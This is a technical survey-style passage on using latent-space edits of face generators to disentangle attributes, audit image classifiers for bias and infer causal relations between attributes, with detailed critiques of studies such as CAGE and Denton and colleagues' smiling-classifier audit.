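Projection corrects a direction after it is fitted, but the fitting itself can also be corrected. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues, 2026) does both for facial muscle movements, which psychologists catalogue as numbered action units. For example, action units 1 and 2 raise the inner and outer parts of the eyebrows and usually occur together, so a direction fitted to action unit 1 alone tends to lift the whole brow.

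The study fitted directions in the semantic space of the diffusion autoencoder, using about 45,000 images of 32 people, labeled with the intensities of 12 action units. When fitting the direction for one unit, it included the labels of related units as extra inputs. These labels account for whatever the units share, so the weights on the latent code explain only the rest.

Some related labels should be left out of the fit. Surprise, for instance, results from several facial movements at once. Among equally surprised faces, those with less of one movement will tend to have more of another, so holding surprise constant would create a correlation between otherwise unrelated movements. Kirchner and colleagues used a causal diagram to decide which labels to include, so the soundness of a direction fitted this way depends on the diagram.

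The expression images had no labels for eyeglasses, beards, gender or age, so Kirchner and colleagues learned directions for these attributes from CelebA and projected them out. They chose what to project out by trial and error, and they warn that projection can weaken an edit if two attributes genuinely overlap. For action units 6 (raising the cheeks) and 12 (pulling up the corners of the mouth), projection removed all the overlap, while adding labels to the fit left a small, anatomically plausible movement of one with the other. A real smile usually involves both, so the more independent edit may be less realistic.

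A structural similarity score, on which 1 means identical, measured how closely the edited pictures matched real photographs of the same person making the movement. Edits along the plain direction scored 0.8125, adding labels raised this to 0.8233, and projection then raised it to 0.8300. With standard errors of about 0.003, the total gain is probably real, but it is small. The score covers the whole picture, so it does not show which other attributes had been changing along with the movement.

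Kirchner and colleagues also found that the average correlation between detected action units fell from 0.16 in real images to 0.09 in generated ones. Some fall was expected however good the directions were, because they had activated exactly one unit in each generated image. Training a detector gave more useful evidence. When trained only on real images, the detector wrongly reported an absent unit about 14% of the time when a related one was present. Adding the generated images cut this to about 6.5%. If the edits had substantially changed related units too, the detector would probably have learned the old associations again.

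### Sparse features in diffusion models

*CASL* provides the most direct evidence that the best features for detecting an attribute differ from the best ones for changing it without affecting others. It trains a sparse autoencoder to represent each h-space activation of a diffusion model as a combination of a few of 65,536 features. A linear map, trained with supervision from CLIP, then ranks the features by their importance for an attribute such as smiling.

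To test how well the top-ranked features alone could identify each attribute, the researchers trained an SVM on only those features. It identified smiles with 67.1% accuracy using one feature, 85.1% using four, and 99.3% using 16. Accuracy also rose with the number of features for the other four attributes, although with 16 features it reached only 81.8% for "big nose" and 85.5% for "young".

Editing, by contrast, became less precise with more features. The researchers measured this with the editing precision ratio, the average change in the target attribute's score divided by the average change in the other attributes' scores. When they changed only the top feature for smiling, the ratio stayed nearly constant as the edit grew stronger. With more than one feature, it fell as the edit grew stronger, and at a fixed strength it fell steadily as they added features. A feature that merely accompanies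 smiling helps a classifier detect smiles, but changing that feature also changes other attributes. This is probably why the ratio fell, and it is also why White's smile vector changed gender.

The comparisons with other editors are weaker. For smiling, the single-feature edit had a ratio of 4.47, against 1.23 for the SVM-based BoundaryDiffusion. For "young", it scored 1.82 against 1.69 for the best competitor, a gap well within the noise for 32 test images. For "big nose", the ratio was only 1.06, so the edit changed the target barely more than it changed other attributes on average. The ratio also uses raw classifier scores, without dividing each by its normal spread as Wu and colleagues did, so attributes whose classifiers give widely spread scores count for more. Because the denominator is an average, the ratio can be high even if one other attribute changes a lot.

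## What an edited image can show about cause

A researcher who can edit one attribute of a picture can run another program on both versions and see whether its answer changes. Let f be that program, such as a network that outputs the probability that a face is smiling. Let G be the generator and d an attribute direction, scaled to the length of the edit. The quantity of interest is

S(d) = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))],

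where E is the average over codes z drawn at random. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, proposed this measure for auditing a smiling classifier. It is an average treatment effect in which the treatment is the shift in the code.

This experiment has one advantage over a medical trial, which is that the researcher sees both outcomes for the same code. Doctors have to compare different people because each patient either takes the drug or does not. If the generator's noise stays fixed, the shift is the only difference between the two runs, so it must have caused the whole change in f's output. The only statistical error comes from sampling the codes, and with 10,000 codes and an f between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average change is at most 0.01.

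The doubtful step is attributing the effect to a named attribute. If d is the normal vector of a beard boundary, S(d) is the effect of adding d to the latent code. It is the effect of beards only if d changes f's output by changing the beard. Similarly, a trial of a pill with several undeclared ingredients can show that the pill works without showing which ingredient is responsible. Weak linear separability matters for the claim about the attribute but not for the claim about the shift, since even a random direction has a well-defined average effect.

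### From the shift to the attribute

Four assumptions connect the two claims:

1. The edit changes the attribute as people see it.
2. The edit changes nothing else that f responds to.
3. The edited images stay realistic.
4. The sampled codes suit the population that the conclusion is about.

The name of a direction may not describe how it changes an image. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of railway cars along directions that another program had named automatically. The direction called "bin" changed the body of the car, and the one called "tracks" changed the picture to a central view down a receding track rather than just adding rails. The names alone would have misled an auditor, who could see what each direction changed only by comparing the pictures from before and after the edit.

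The usual way to check an edit is to measure the attribute again in the edited image. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), a method for editing images with a text-to-image model, calls this test effectiveness and uses separately trained predictors for it. Human judgement is a stricter test. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators checked whether each edit had changed the sex-related features of a face correctly and preserved the rest. The resulting test sets contain 720 pairs of images from CelebA and 632 from LFW, both collections of face photographs. However, the faces that pass this screening are those that the editor handles well, and f might respond differently to the others.

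The second assumption allows the edit to change the background if f ignores backgrounds. But nobody knows in advance what f ignores, and the audit is usually meant to find out. Bender and colleagues give the example of a classifier for blond hair trained on CelebA, where blond hair often goes with being female and wearing heavy makeup. An edit along that classifier's normal vector can change both hair colour and apparent gender. If the classifier's answer flips, either change could be responsible.

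Projection and re-scoring, described in the previous section, deal with this for labelled attributes. Other checks do not need a list of attributes. *Causal-Adapter* scores minimality by distance in a latent space, where an edited image should move away from its original class but no further than real members of the new class. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies a more direct check to current text-guided editors, including FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, because they still make unintended changes. A detector and a segmentation model mark the region that the edit should affect, and the edit passes only if enough changes inside the region and little changes outside it. This works for replacing a seagull with a pigeon, but not for ageing, which affects the whole face. An edit that added both lipstick and a smile would also pass if the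 region were drawn around the mouth.

Editing a real photograph introduces another unwanted change, because the generator rarely reproduces the photograph exactly. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, therefore compared each edited face with the generator's reconstruction of the original face, which shares the same reconstruction errors. Comparing the edited face with the photograph would have counted those errors as part of the edit's effect.

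Realism matters because f's output for an impossible face may be a poor guide to its outputs for photographs. Researchers often measure realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features across two sets of images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that standard FID often misses artefacts in edited images because the edited images are so similar to the originals. The paper instead compares small windows of the images, and also counts how often a face detector fails to find a face.

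The requirements can conflict, because longer edits and projection both tend to move codes further from those the generator was trained on. Bender and colleagues limit each edited component to the range they observed in a validation set, but acknowledge that this does not constrain the edited representation as a whole. For example, a child's face and a full beard are each within the normal range, but a child's face with a full beard is not.

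The last assumption concerns which people the average effect describes. Codes drawn at random represent the generator's own population, which resembles its training photographs. Suppose an edit raises f's score by 0.2 for men and lowers it by 0.2 for women. The average effect is zero if the generator draws equal numbers of each, and 0.1 if three quarters of its faces are men, although f has not changed. Reporting the effect separately for each group solves this problem when the groups are known. Otherwise the researcher can reweight the codes or start from photographs of the people in question. Denton and colleagues point out that editing can also produce combinations of characteristics that are rare in test photographs. This is an advantage, although the generator's training photographs will also contain few examples of them.

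### Should the hair turn grey when the face ages?

Even a perfect editor could not settle every question about "changing age and nothing else". Hair often turns grey with age, so the researcher must decide whether to let it. Suppose that a program scores how attractive a face looks, and that it gives these invented scores to four versions of the same person:

| | Dark hair | Grey hair |
|---|---|---|
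| Young face | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Old face | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Assume that the person has dark hair when young and would have grey hair when old. The total effect of ageing compares the young face with dark hair to the old face with grey hair, and is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. The direct effect keeps the hair as it was and is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. Hair colour is a mediator here, meaning a variable through which age affects the outcome. In symbols, let M(a) be the hair colour the person would have at age a, and Y(a, m) the program's score for a face of age a with hair colour m. Then

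total effect = Y(old, M(old)) − Y(young, M(young)),

direct effect = Y(old, M(young)) − Y(young, M(young)).

"All else equal" can describe either the total effect or the direct effect of age. For the total effect, everything that age does not influence stays the same, and for the direct effect, the hair does too. The total effect seems right for asking how the program would treat the same person in thirty years, and the direct effect for asking whether it penalises an old face as such.

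The remaining part, the indirect effect through hair, has more than one definition. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) subtracts the direct effect from the total, which here gives 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), which applies these definitions to edited images, keeps the face young and changes only the hair, which gives 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08. Under this second definition, the direct and indirect effects add up to −0.18 rather than −0.20, because grey hair lowers the old face's score more than the young one's. By a theorem in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from old to young with grey hair throughout. The reverse change raises the score by 0.12, so the total is −0.08 − 0.12 = −0.20.

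An age direction taken directly from a classifier does not in general give either the total or the direct effect. It greys the hair by an amount that depends on the overlap between age and hair colour in the latent space, which comes from correlations in the training photographs. It may also change attributes that ageing does not affect. For example, Shen and colleagues' uncorrected age edits tended to make faces male. To estimate a total effect, a researcher would hold gender fixed and let the hair go grey by a realistic amount. To estimate a direct effect, they would hold gender and hair colour fixed. Choosing which attributes to project out therefore requires a causal assumption that the latent codes cannot supply. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) similarly argues that a generator without a causal model samples from the observed data and does not account for the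 effects of an intervention.

Dash and colleagues raised this objection against Denton and colleagues' method. They give the example of a classifier for chest scans, where it would be unrealistic to change a person's age without changing the relative size of their organs, which age affects. Their own method, ImageCFGen, uses a structural causal model, a diagram of which attributes affect which, with an equation for each arrow. An encoder infers a latent code from the photograph and its attributes. The researcher then changes one attribute, the equations update every attribute it affects, and a generator draws the face from the original code and the updated attributes.

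Dash and colleagues used the method to audit a network that classifies CelebA faces as attractive or not. Their bias measure is the share of images whose label changes to "attractive" minus the share whose label changes the other way. Giving faces black hair produced a bias of 0.018, and giving them both black hair and pale skin produced 0.158. The figures were 0.041 and 0.164 for brown hair, and −0.020 and 0.073 for blond hair. Flipping the images horizontally gave −0.009. Adding pale skin raised the bias by roughly 0.09 to 0.14 for all three hair colours, which is fairly convincing evidence that whatever the generator draws for "pale" makes the network more likely to label a face attractive.

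These figures do not test the objection, because the causal diagram for this analysis has no arrows between the attributes, which makes total and direct effects the same. An appendix covers a case in which age affects hair colour. The method also needs a correct diagram, which Dash and colleagues list as a limitation. If the diagram is wrong, the edits will carry the error into the audit.

### The smiling classifier

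Denton and colleagues' audit shows how well the assumptions hold in practice. They trained a Progressive GAN on CelebA faces at 128 by 128 pixels, with codes of 128 numbers, and then trained an encoder to recover the code of a generated picture. They ran the encoder on real photographs and paired the resulting codes with the CelebA annotators' labels, so they did not need an auxiliary classifier to score generated faces. But the encoder had learned only from generated pictures, so its codes for photographs are approximations.

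For each attribute, they took 800 codes with it and 800 without, fitted a linear classifier to 80% of them, and used the unit normal vector of its hyperplane as the attribute direction. Many CelebA attributes are correlated with smiling, so they made smiling equally common in the two groups to keep it out of the directions. They did the same for the "male" label. White's balanced averages correct for correlated attributes in much the same way. With so few codes, the directions are noisy, probably off by around 30 degrees for an attribute that a hyperplane predicts with 75% accuracy.

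Denton and colleagues tested a network trained on the same photographs to detect smiles, with an accuracy of 89.3%. They measured the average change in its score and how often a unit step flipped its yes-or-no answer. A unit step is one standard deviation of the codes along the direction, much shorter than the distances at which Shen and colleagues saw faces degrade. The first two columns of the table below give the flips as a share of the faces that began with each answer. The last two give the classifier's errors on real photographs with and without the attribute.

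| Direction added | Smiling to not smiling (%) | Not smiling to smiling (%) | Unsmiling photographs called smiling, with / without (%) | Smiling photographs called unsmiling, with / without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 7.0 | 2.6 | 13.4 / 17.7 | 6.5 / 8.2 |
| Five o'clock shadow | 11.8 | 2.2 | 12.0 / 14.7 | 8.1 / 6.8 |
| Goatee | 12.4 | 0.9 | 10.5 / 14.7 | 13.0 / 6.7 |
| No beard | 0.8 | 11.8 | 15.3 / 10.7 | 6.4 / 11.7 |
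| Heavy makeup | 1.6 | 12.4 | 19.0 / 12.3 | 4.1 / 9.8 |
| Lipstick | 1.7 | 16.3 | 17.5 / 12.1 | 4.2 / 11.3 |

If the classifier initially labels half of the generated faces "smiling", editing them along the lipstick direction raises that share by about 7 percentage points. The edits also flip the label more often one way than the other, which random damage to the images would not easily explain. The classifier's errors on photographs agree with the effects of the edits for five of the six attributes. It more often mistakes unsmiling faces for smiling ones, and less often misses real smiles, on faces with lipstick, heavy makeup or no beard. The reverse is true for faces with a goatee or a five o'clock shadow. The evidence for "young" is mixed.

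The agreement is useful evidence because the photographs do not depend on the generator, but it does not isolate lipstick as the cause. The photographs show the same pattern between women and men, with 16.5% of unsmiling women classified as smiling, compared with 11.9% of unsmiling men. The edits might have separated makeup from gender, but Denton and colleagues observed that moving along the makeup direction sometimes removed a beard or changed the length of the hair, even after balancing. The five attributes that agree are all associated with gender. The classifier very likely responds to something in that cluster, but these results cannot identify what it is.

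Another, less interesting explanation is that the edits change the mouth. Denton and colleagues looked at example images and found that the expression stayed constant along many directions, including youth, makeup and five o'clock shadow. It changed along the high cheekbones direction, so they concluded that they could not use that direction to learn about bias. The lipstick result is somewhat suspect, because the edit alters the part of the face that shows the smile.

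In another check, they picked pairs of codes whose pictures the classifier called smiling, sampled new codes on the line between them, and found that 98% of these also counted as smiling. If the classifier's boundary in latent space were a hyperplane, the figure would be 100%, since a straight line between two points on the same side never crosses it. The result is good evidence that the classifier's answer is close to linearly separable in this latent space. It doesn't show whether the mouth moves when someone adds lipstick, because the same classifier scores every picture.

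In a later version of the paper, Denton and colleagues set out the conditions more carefully, including that moving along the attribute direction must not affect whether people see a smile. They inspected random pictures and found support for this, but left a large test with human raters to future work. Balakrishnan and colleagues did have people rate their generated faces. Denton and colleagues also warned that the latent space "contains no model of causation". In their view, saying that the generator has learned that ageing changes hair colour makes no more sense than saying it has learned that changing hair colour causes ageing.

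This fairly answers part of Dash and colleagues' objection. Denton and colleagues changed visible characteristics of a picture and measured one program's response; they did not claim to age a person. They also declined to edit along the "male" label, partly because such an edit would only alter a bundle of features that people read as signs of gender. The rest of the objection still applies, because several of the other directions also changed a bundle of features.

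### Searching for the attribute

The audit can also run in reverse. Instead of naming an attribute and measuring its effect, a researcher can look for the direction that changes f the most and then work out what it does to the picture. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, did this to find biases that nobody had thought to test. Their method generates a row of N images along a candidate direction w and computes

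L = −log[(1/(N − 1)) Σ |f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ)|],

where xᵢ is the i-th image in the row. The loss is low when f's output varies a lot along the row, so gradient descent on w finds a direction to which f is sensitive. Left alone, the search would return the attribute that f is supposed to detect. A gender classifier reacts most strongly to gender. Li and Xu therefore added a penalty on the overlap between w and the normal vectors of the target attribute and of any biases already known. A person then looks at the images and names what changes.

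In StyleGAN's W space, with a gender classifier as f and with age, eyeglasses, pose and smile already listed as known, the search found a direction for lighting and another that made men balder and changed the length of women's hair. With generators for other kinds of picture, it found two influences that few people would have proposed in advance. A bedroom classifier seemed to respond to the number of beds, and a tower classifier to whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower.

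Li and Xu also measured how close the directions came to a reference direction for a known bias. The average absolute cosine was only 0.23 and 0.17 on two synthetic datasets, 0.06 for a face classifier trained on CelebA and 0.17 for one trained on FFHQ. The synthetic datasets used 10-dimensional latent spaces, where a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.26 with any fixed direction. In the 512 dimensions used for faces, the random average is 0.035, and about one random direction in six would reach 0.06. The FFHQ figure averages two settings, 0.28 and 0.06, so only one of the four face settings clearly recovered its reference.

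The search did find directions that affect the classifier f. On faces, f's output varied between two and sixteen times as much along them as along those of the baseline, a method that looks for separate factors of variation without consulting the classifier. But a classifier can respond to many things, so these directions need not be the ones the researchers had in mind. The method is therefore good at finding candidate causes, but naming them is a separate problem. Li and Xu asked ten people to name what changed along rows of face images. In one of four settings the most common answer was age, which the penalty was supposed to exclude, followed by skin tone with 36%. As they note, if two attributes vary together along a row, people cannot tell which one caused the change in f.

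Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, tried to automate the naming. They look for a separate edit for each face by taking small steps in the direction that raises f fastest,

z ← z + η∇f(G(z)),

where η is the step size. A face that f scores below 0.5 moves until its score reaches 0.75, and other faces move the opposite way until they reach 0.25. To describe the result, they fitted a logistic regression for each of a set of CelebA attributes to the StyleGAN3 codes of 10,000 photographs. An attribute's importance is the change in its predicted probability between the original code and the edited one. Averaged over 100 edited faces, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows came out as marks of youth, attractiveness and femininity for the three classifiers they tested.

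This takes little extra work, since it reuses the latent space and needs no new image classifiers, but the scores show which attributes changed along with f's answer, not which ones caused the answer to change. If f responds only to lipstick and the generator tends to draw lipstick and eye makeup together, both will score highly. The scores also come from linear models that read the latent code, and Doubinsky and colleagues' experiments with digits showed that such a model can register a change that doesn't appear in the image. Missing labels can also make the scores misleading. One edit for a gender classifier visibly removed the hair below the ears, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the method tended to attribute the change to wavy hair, the closest available label. Goldwasser and Hooker acknowledge this problem, and also that some photographs reconstruct poorly.

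A more causal version would change the candidate attributes one at a time, as Bender and colleagues do. They started from a public dictionary of 6,144 directions and used a sparse regression to pick out the few that seemed to matter to a classifier of freight and passenger cars. They then edited images along each of these directions separately. An edit counts only if the classifier's own prediction changes on the generated image and re-encoding that image confirms that the intended component moved the right way. Edits along the "tracks" direction passed this test 40 times. Graffiti, which other researchers had already reported as a false cue for freight cars, also ranked highly.

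The confirmation step does not check whether the other components stayed fixed, so the second assumption remains unsettled. Bender and colleagues got better evidence by repairing the classifier. They added images edited along the tracks direction to the training set, with their original labels, and trained the classifier further. Its average accuracy across groups defined by car type and the presence of tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which cut the average error by about a fifth. A direction that merely fooled the classifier would probably not have helped in this way, but this was one direction in one classifier, and the paper's first author decided which directions were spurious.

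## Cause and effect between attributes inside a generator

In the audits described so far, a researcher edits a face and records how an outside classifier's output changes. Researchers can run the same experiment on the generator itself. If changing a face from female to male usually adds a mustache, while adding a mustache rarely changes the apparent gender, the generator behaves as if gender causes mustaches. *Controllable Generative Modeling via Causal Reasoning* (Bose, Monti and Grover, 2022) introduces a method called CAGE that is based on this asymmetry.

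The result describes the trained generator, not people. In StyleGAN, a single latent code determines both a face's gender and whether it has a mustache, so no component stores the gender and passes it to another that draws mustaches. In CAGE, the "cause" is a move of the code along one attribute's direction, and the "effect" is the resulting change in a second attribute. Bose and colleagues say that the relationships inside a generator can differ arbitrarily from those that produced its training photographs. CAGE therefore has a different aim from causal discovery, which tries to work out from data how things affect each other in the world. It also differs from methods such as CausalGAN and CausalVAE, in which researchers choose the causal structure first and train a generator to follow it.

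### How CAGE works

CAGE needs a trained generator, an encoder that finds the latent code of a photograph, and photographs with yes-or-no labels for two attributes. For gender and mustaches, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Encode the labelled photographs.
2. Fit a linear classifier to the codes for each attribute, and take the unit normal vector of each boundary.
3. Draw new random codes, and use the gender classifier to decide which side of the gender boundary each one is on.
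4. Move each code towards the other side by adding a multiple α of the gender normal vector.
5. Score each code for "mustache" before and after the move, and average the change over all the codes.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the roles swapped, moving codes along the mustache direction and scoring gender.

The effect for a single code z, which Bose and colleagues call the generative individual treatment effect, is

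τ(z) = m(z; do(male)) − m(z; do(female)),

where m is the mustache score and "do" means that the researcher sets the attribute by moving the code. If the score is 0.05 for the female version of a face and 0.45 for the male version, the effect for that code is 0.40. The average over many random codes is the generative average treatment effect, or GATE.

To decide which attribute is the cause, CAGE compares the sizes of the two averages:

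Δτ = |GATE(gender on mustache)| − |GATE(mustache on gender)|.

A positive Δτ means that gender is the cause, and a negative Δτ suggests the reverse. If the averages were 0.30 and 0.10, Δτ would be 0.20.

CAGE also tests significance by shuffling the labels of the supposed cause and repeating the procedure many times. Shuffled labels produce essentially random directions, which show how large an effect can arise by chance. Bose and colleagues used 100 random directions for faces and called an effect significant if its p-value was below 0.05. The test can distinguish an effect from noise, but not from ordinary entanglement. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any boundary's normal vector, so two boundaries whose normal vectors are only slightly aligned would pass.

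### What CAGE assumes

The general framework allows a code to follow any path, but the version that Bose and colleagues tested moves codes in straight lines. They therefore list as an assumption that the latent space "must be linearly separable with respect to the attributes of interest". They also assume that the generator produces good images across its whole latent space, including for edited codes, because otherwise image flaws could cause the measured effects. Finally, they assume that the classifiers are accurate and calibrated, which means that among faces given a 70% chance of a mustache, about 70% have one.

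CAGE also relies on three standard assumptions from the study of treatments. Nothing may influence both the treatment and the outcome (unconfoundedness), every unit must have some chance of receiving each treatment (positivity), and one unit's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Unconfoundedness holds for the move because the researcher chooses it, but the move may change more than gender. Bose and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify these assumptions on real images, but cite Denton and colleagues, among others, as evidence that the assumptions often hold in practice.

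### Two tests with a known answer

Bose and colleagues first tested CAGE on data with a known causal structure. In one dataset, each point on a plane came from either a group of eight Gaussian clusters or a group of three. The group was the cause, and the effect was whether the average of the point's two coordinates was below 2.5. They trained a normalizing flow on 5,000 points, and CAGE correctly identified the group as the cause. The GATE was much larger than the GATEs from the shuffled labels.

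Bose and colleagues then trained the flow with its input variables in the causal order and in the reverse order, and CAGE gave the same direction both times. They take this as a sign that a model can learn an internal order that differs from the true one. It could also mean that CAGE's result does not depend on the order built into the model.

The other dataset, Morpho-MNIST, consists of handwritten digits altered so that thicker strokes make a digit brighter. CAGE again found the right direction, from thickness to brightness, but the images were less convincing. When Bose and colleagues thinned the digits, the strokes developed holes, and the average brightness stayed the same because the background became brighter.

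*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) reproduces the equation for this dataset, which implies that a typical digit should dim from about 204 to 115 (on a scale up to 255) when its thickness falls from 3 to 2. Bose and colleagues count the brighter background as evidence that thickness influences brightness in the generator. That is the correct causal direction, but the effect is wrong, because a thinner digit should be darker.

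### Faces

For faces, Bose and colleagues took a StyleGAN2 pretrained on FFHQ and fine-tuned it on a tenth of CelebA-HQ. They first measured how well an SVM separated ten attributes in its latent space. Test accuracy was highest for gender (90.0%), followed by blond hair (84.8%), goatee (83.2%), mustache (79.7%), smiling (79.6%), age (75.1%), rosy cheeks (72.8%), baldness (70.8%), brown hair (65.4%) and pointy nose (64.6%).

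Their only comment on poor separability is that the relationships CAGE finds for attributes such as pointy nose and brown hair are "less reliable". They do not estimate how much less reliable, or give a minimum accuracy for a pair. The main results cover only pairs they consider separable enough, including pairs with baldness. An appendix covers the two weakest attributes, for which CAGE's result was that a pointy nose causes brown hair. Making noses more pointed shifted hair from dark brown towards blond, while making hair browner barely changed the nose.

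This result is hard to trust because step 3 has an accuracy of 64.6%. It assigns about a third of the codes to the wrong side of the boundary, so many of the "treated" faces already had a pointy nose. By Sheppard's formula, the signed distance from the boundary accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in how pointy a nose is. Moving a code perpendicular to the boundary probably changes many other things, possibly including hair colour.

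The next table shows the other pairs for which CAGE found a cause, and the results of a study in which people judged the realism of edited pictures.

| Inferred cause | Inferred effect | SVM accuracy, cause / effect (%) | Preferred changing the cause, same starting picture (%) | Preferred changing the cause, same target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Mustache | 90.0 / 79.7 | 77 | 17 |
| Gender | Goatee | 90.0 / 83.2 | 85 | 30 |
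| Gender | Rosy cheeks | 90.0 / 72.8 | 61 | 32 |
| Gender | Blond hair | 90.0 / 84.8 | 52 | 42 |
| Gender | Baldness | 90.0 / 70.8 | 52 | 46 |
| Baldness | Age | 70.8 / 75.1 | 94 | 19 |

The last row shows most clearly that CAGE describes the generator rather than the world. Making a face balder also made it look considerably older, while making it older added less baldness, so by CAGE's measure baldness causes age. Bose and colleagues note that this contradicts biology, and they see finding such contradictions as a use for CAGE, because they show where a generator has learned something that would be harmful in an application.

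Their descriptions of example pictures don't always support the causal direction they infer. They conclude that gender causes goatees, yet they report that changing a face from female to male did not add a goatee. The average effect could still differ from what a few examples show.

### Correlation and independence

To show that CAGE does more than detect correlation, Bose and colleagues use the example of smiling and gender, which they describe as highly correlated in CelebA-HQ, with "14.2% males vs. 32.8% females" smiling. In generated faces, the figures were 10.0% and 36.0%. Using CAGE, they still found the two attributes independent, because changing either one did not change the other.

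However, the figures are probably shares of the whole collection, since they add up to 47%, close to the share of all CelebA faces that smile. If so, the difference mostly reflects the larger number of women. Shen and colleagues found smile and gender scores almost uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ. The finding of independence is therefore correct, but reaching it was not a difficult test.

Another check compared codes that the classifier already placed on the "male" side with codes that Bose and colleagues had moved there. The maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are, was large for every pair. This shows that moving codes differs from selecting them, but adding the same long step to every code would produce a large discrepancy for almost any direction, whether or not the move corresponds to a meaningful intervention.

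Bose and colleagues also ran three standard causal discovery algorithms on the classifiers' outputs. The algorithms mostly disagreed, which the researchers expected because each algorithm makes different assumptions. The true structure inside the generator is unknown, so the disagreement doesn't show that CAGE is right.

### What the human study measured

For each pair of attributes, Bose and colleagues compared editing the cause with editing the effect in two settings. In the "same source" setting, both edits start from one picture, such as a man without a mustache, who becomes either a woman without a mustache or a man with one. In the "same destination" setting, the edits start from different pictures and end at the same combination of attributes. For example, changing a woman's gender and removing a man's mustache can both produce a man without a mustache. For each pair of attributes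 in each setting, the researchers produced 100 pairs of pictures, and three online workers judged which picture in each pair looked more realistic.

When edits started from the same picture, the workers preferred those that changed the cause, by 70% to 30% overall. When edits had the same target, they preferred those that changed the effect, by 69% to 31%. The paper's introduction gives "average improvements of 66.7% and 83.3%", but these figures seem to be the shares of attribute pairs with a clear preference (four of six and five of six), not the size of any improvement.

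These results are useful for choosing an edit, but they are weak evidence about causes. Removing a mustache changes a small part of the picture, while changing gender alters most of the face, so the smaller edit would probably look more realistic whichever attribute was the cause. When the edits start from the same picture, changing gender could have its advantage because its boundary is better, or because combinations such as a woman with a goatee are rare. The workers most strongly preferred changing baldness over changing age, which doesn't reflect how people age.

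### What decides the direction

The direction rule has a deeper problem. Step 5 can use either the linear classifier on the latent code or a separate classifier on the generated image, and the pseudocode uses the linear one. The geometry is then the same in both directions, because a step of length α along either normal vector moves the code αc units relative to the other boundary, where c is the cosine between the two vectors. Any difference between the two GATEs must therefore come from how the classifiers convert distance into probability.

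Suppose two attributes each appear in half of the faces, c is 0.5, and the step is two units long, so each move shifts codes one unit relative to the other boundary. A hyperplane separates attribute A with 90% accuracy and attribute B with 65%. Under the Gaussian assumptions behind Sheppard's formula, a calibrated classifier's average probability rises from 50% to 83% for A but only to 68% for B, because the code contains less information about B. The GATE of B on A is therefore 0.33, and the GATE of A on B is 0.18. CAGE would identify B as the cause only because B is less linearly separable.

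This could explain why CAGE identified baldness as the cause of age and a pointy nose as the cause of brown hair, since the supposed cause had the lower accuracy in both cases. It does not explain the results for gender, which had the highest accuracy and was still identified as the cause. Those results could come from a real asymmetry in the generator or from differences in how widely codes spread in different directions. In a space such as W, a step of fixed length is smaller relative to the spread of codes along a direction in which they vary a lot.

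In the earlier toy generator that drew eyeglasses on every very old face, ageing a face can add glasses, but adding glasses does not age it. An image classifier would detect this asymmetry, whereas the linear boundary for glasses would barely respond to ageing. The image classifier is therefore the better choice for claims about which attribute affects the other.

### Necessity and sufficiency scores

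In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) study a classifier, separate from the generator, that labels faces attractive or unattractive. They use two measures of an attribute's effect on the label, and the results depend on what they assume about the attributes. The probability of necessity is the chance that a face with the attribute, labeled attractive, would lose that label if the attribute changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a face without the attribute, labeled unattractive, would be labeled attractive if the attribute were added.

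For example, suppose 80 young faces count as attractive and 60 of them lose the label when aged. The necessity of youth is then 60/80, or 0.75. If 40 old faces count as unattractive and 10 of them gain the label when made young, the sufficiency of youth is 10/40, or 0.25. An average effect would combine the two, while these scores separate them by starting from different groups of faces.

The edits do not require linear separability. Alipour and colleagues trained a small neural network, the shift predictor, which takes a StyleGAN2 code and a list of desired attributes and outputs a new code. Its training loss has two parts:

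L = L_attributes + γ‖ẑ − z‖.

The first part of the loss is low when an image classifier finds the desired attributes in the new picture, and the second penalises distance between the original code z and the new code ẑ. The weight γ sets the balance between the two parts. The network can learn a different direction for each face, and it needs no hand-labelled codes.

They used six attributes to explain the attractiveness label: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, mustache, youth and maleness. They estimated the scores from 200 generated faces. Increasing makeup, youth or blondness was most likely to change the label from "unattractive" to "attractive", and increasing baldness, maleness or mustache was most likely to remove the "attractive" label.

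As a check, they replaced the attractiveness classifier with a logistic regression on the attribute scores, whose weights they could read directly. Attributes with large negative weights, such as maleness and baldness, had high necessity scores when increased, and youth and makeup, which had large positive weights, had high sufficiency scores. This shows that the necessity and sufficiency scores recover a simple known rule. However, the attribute scores came from the same classifier that had supervised the shift predictor, so an error in that classifier would affect both sides of the comparison.

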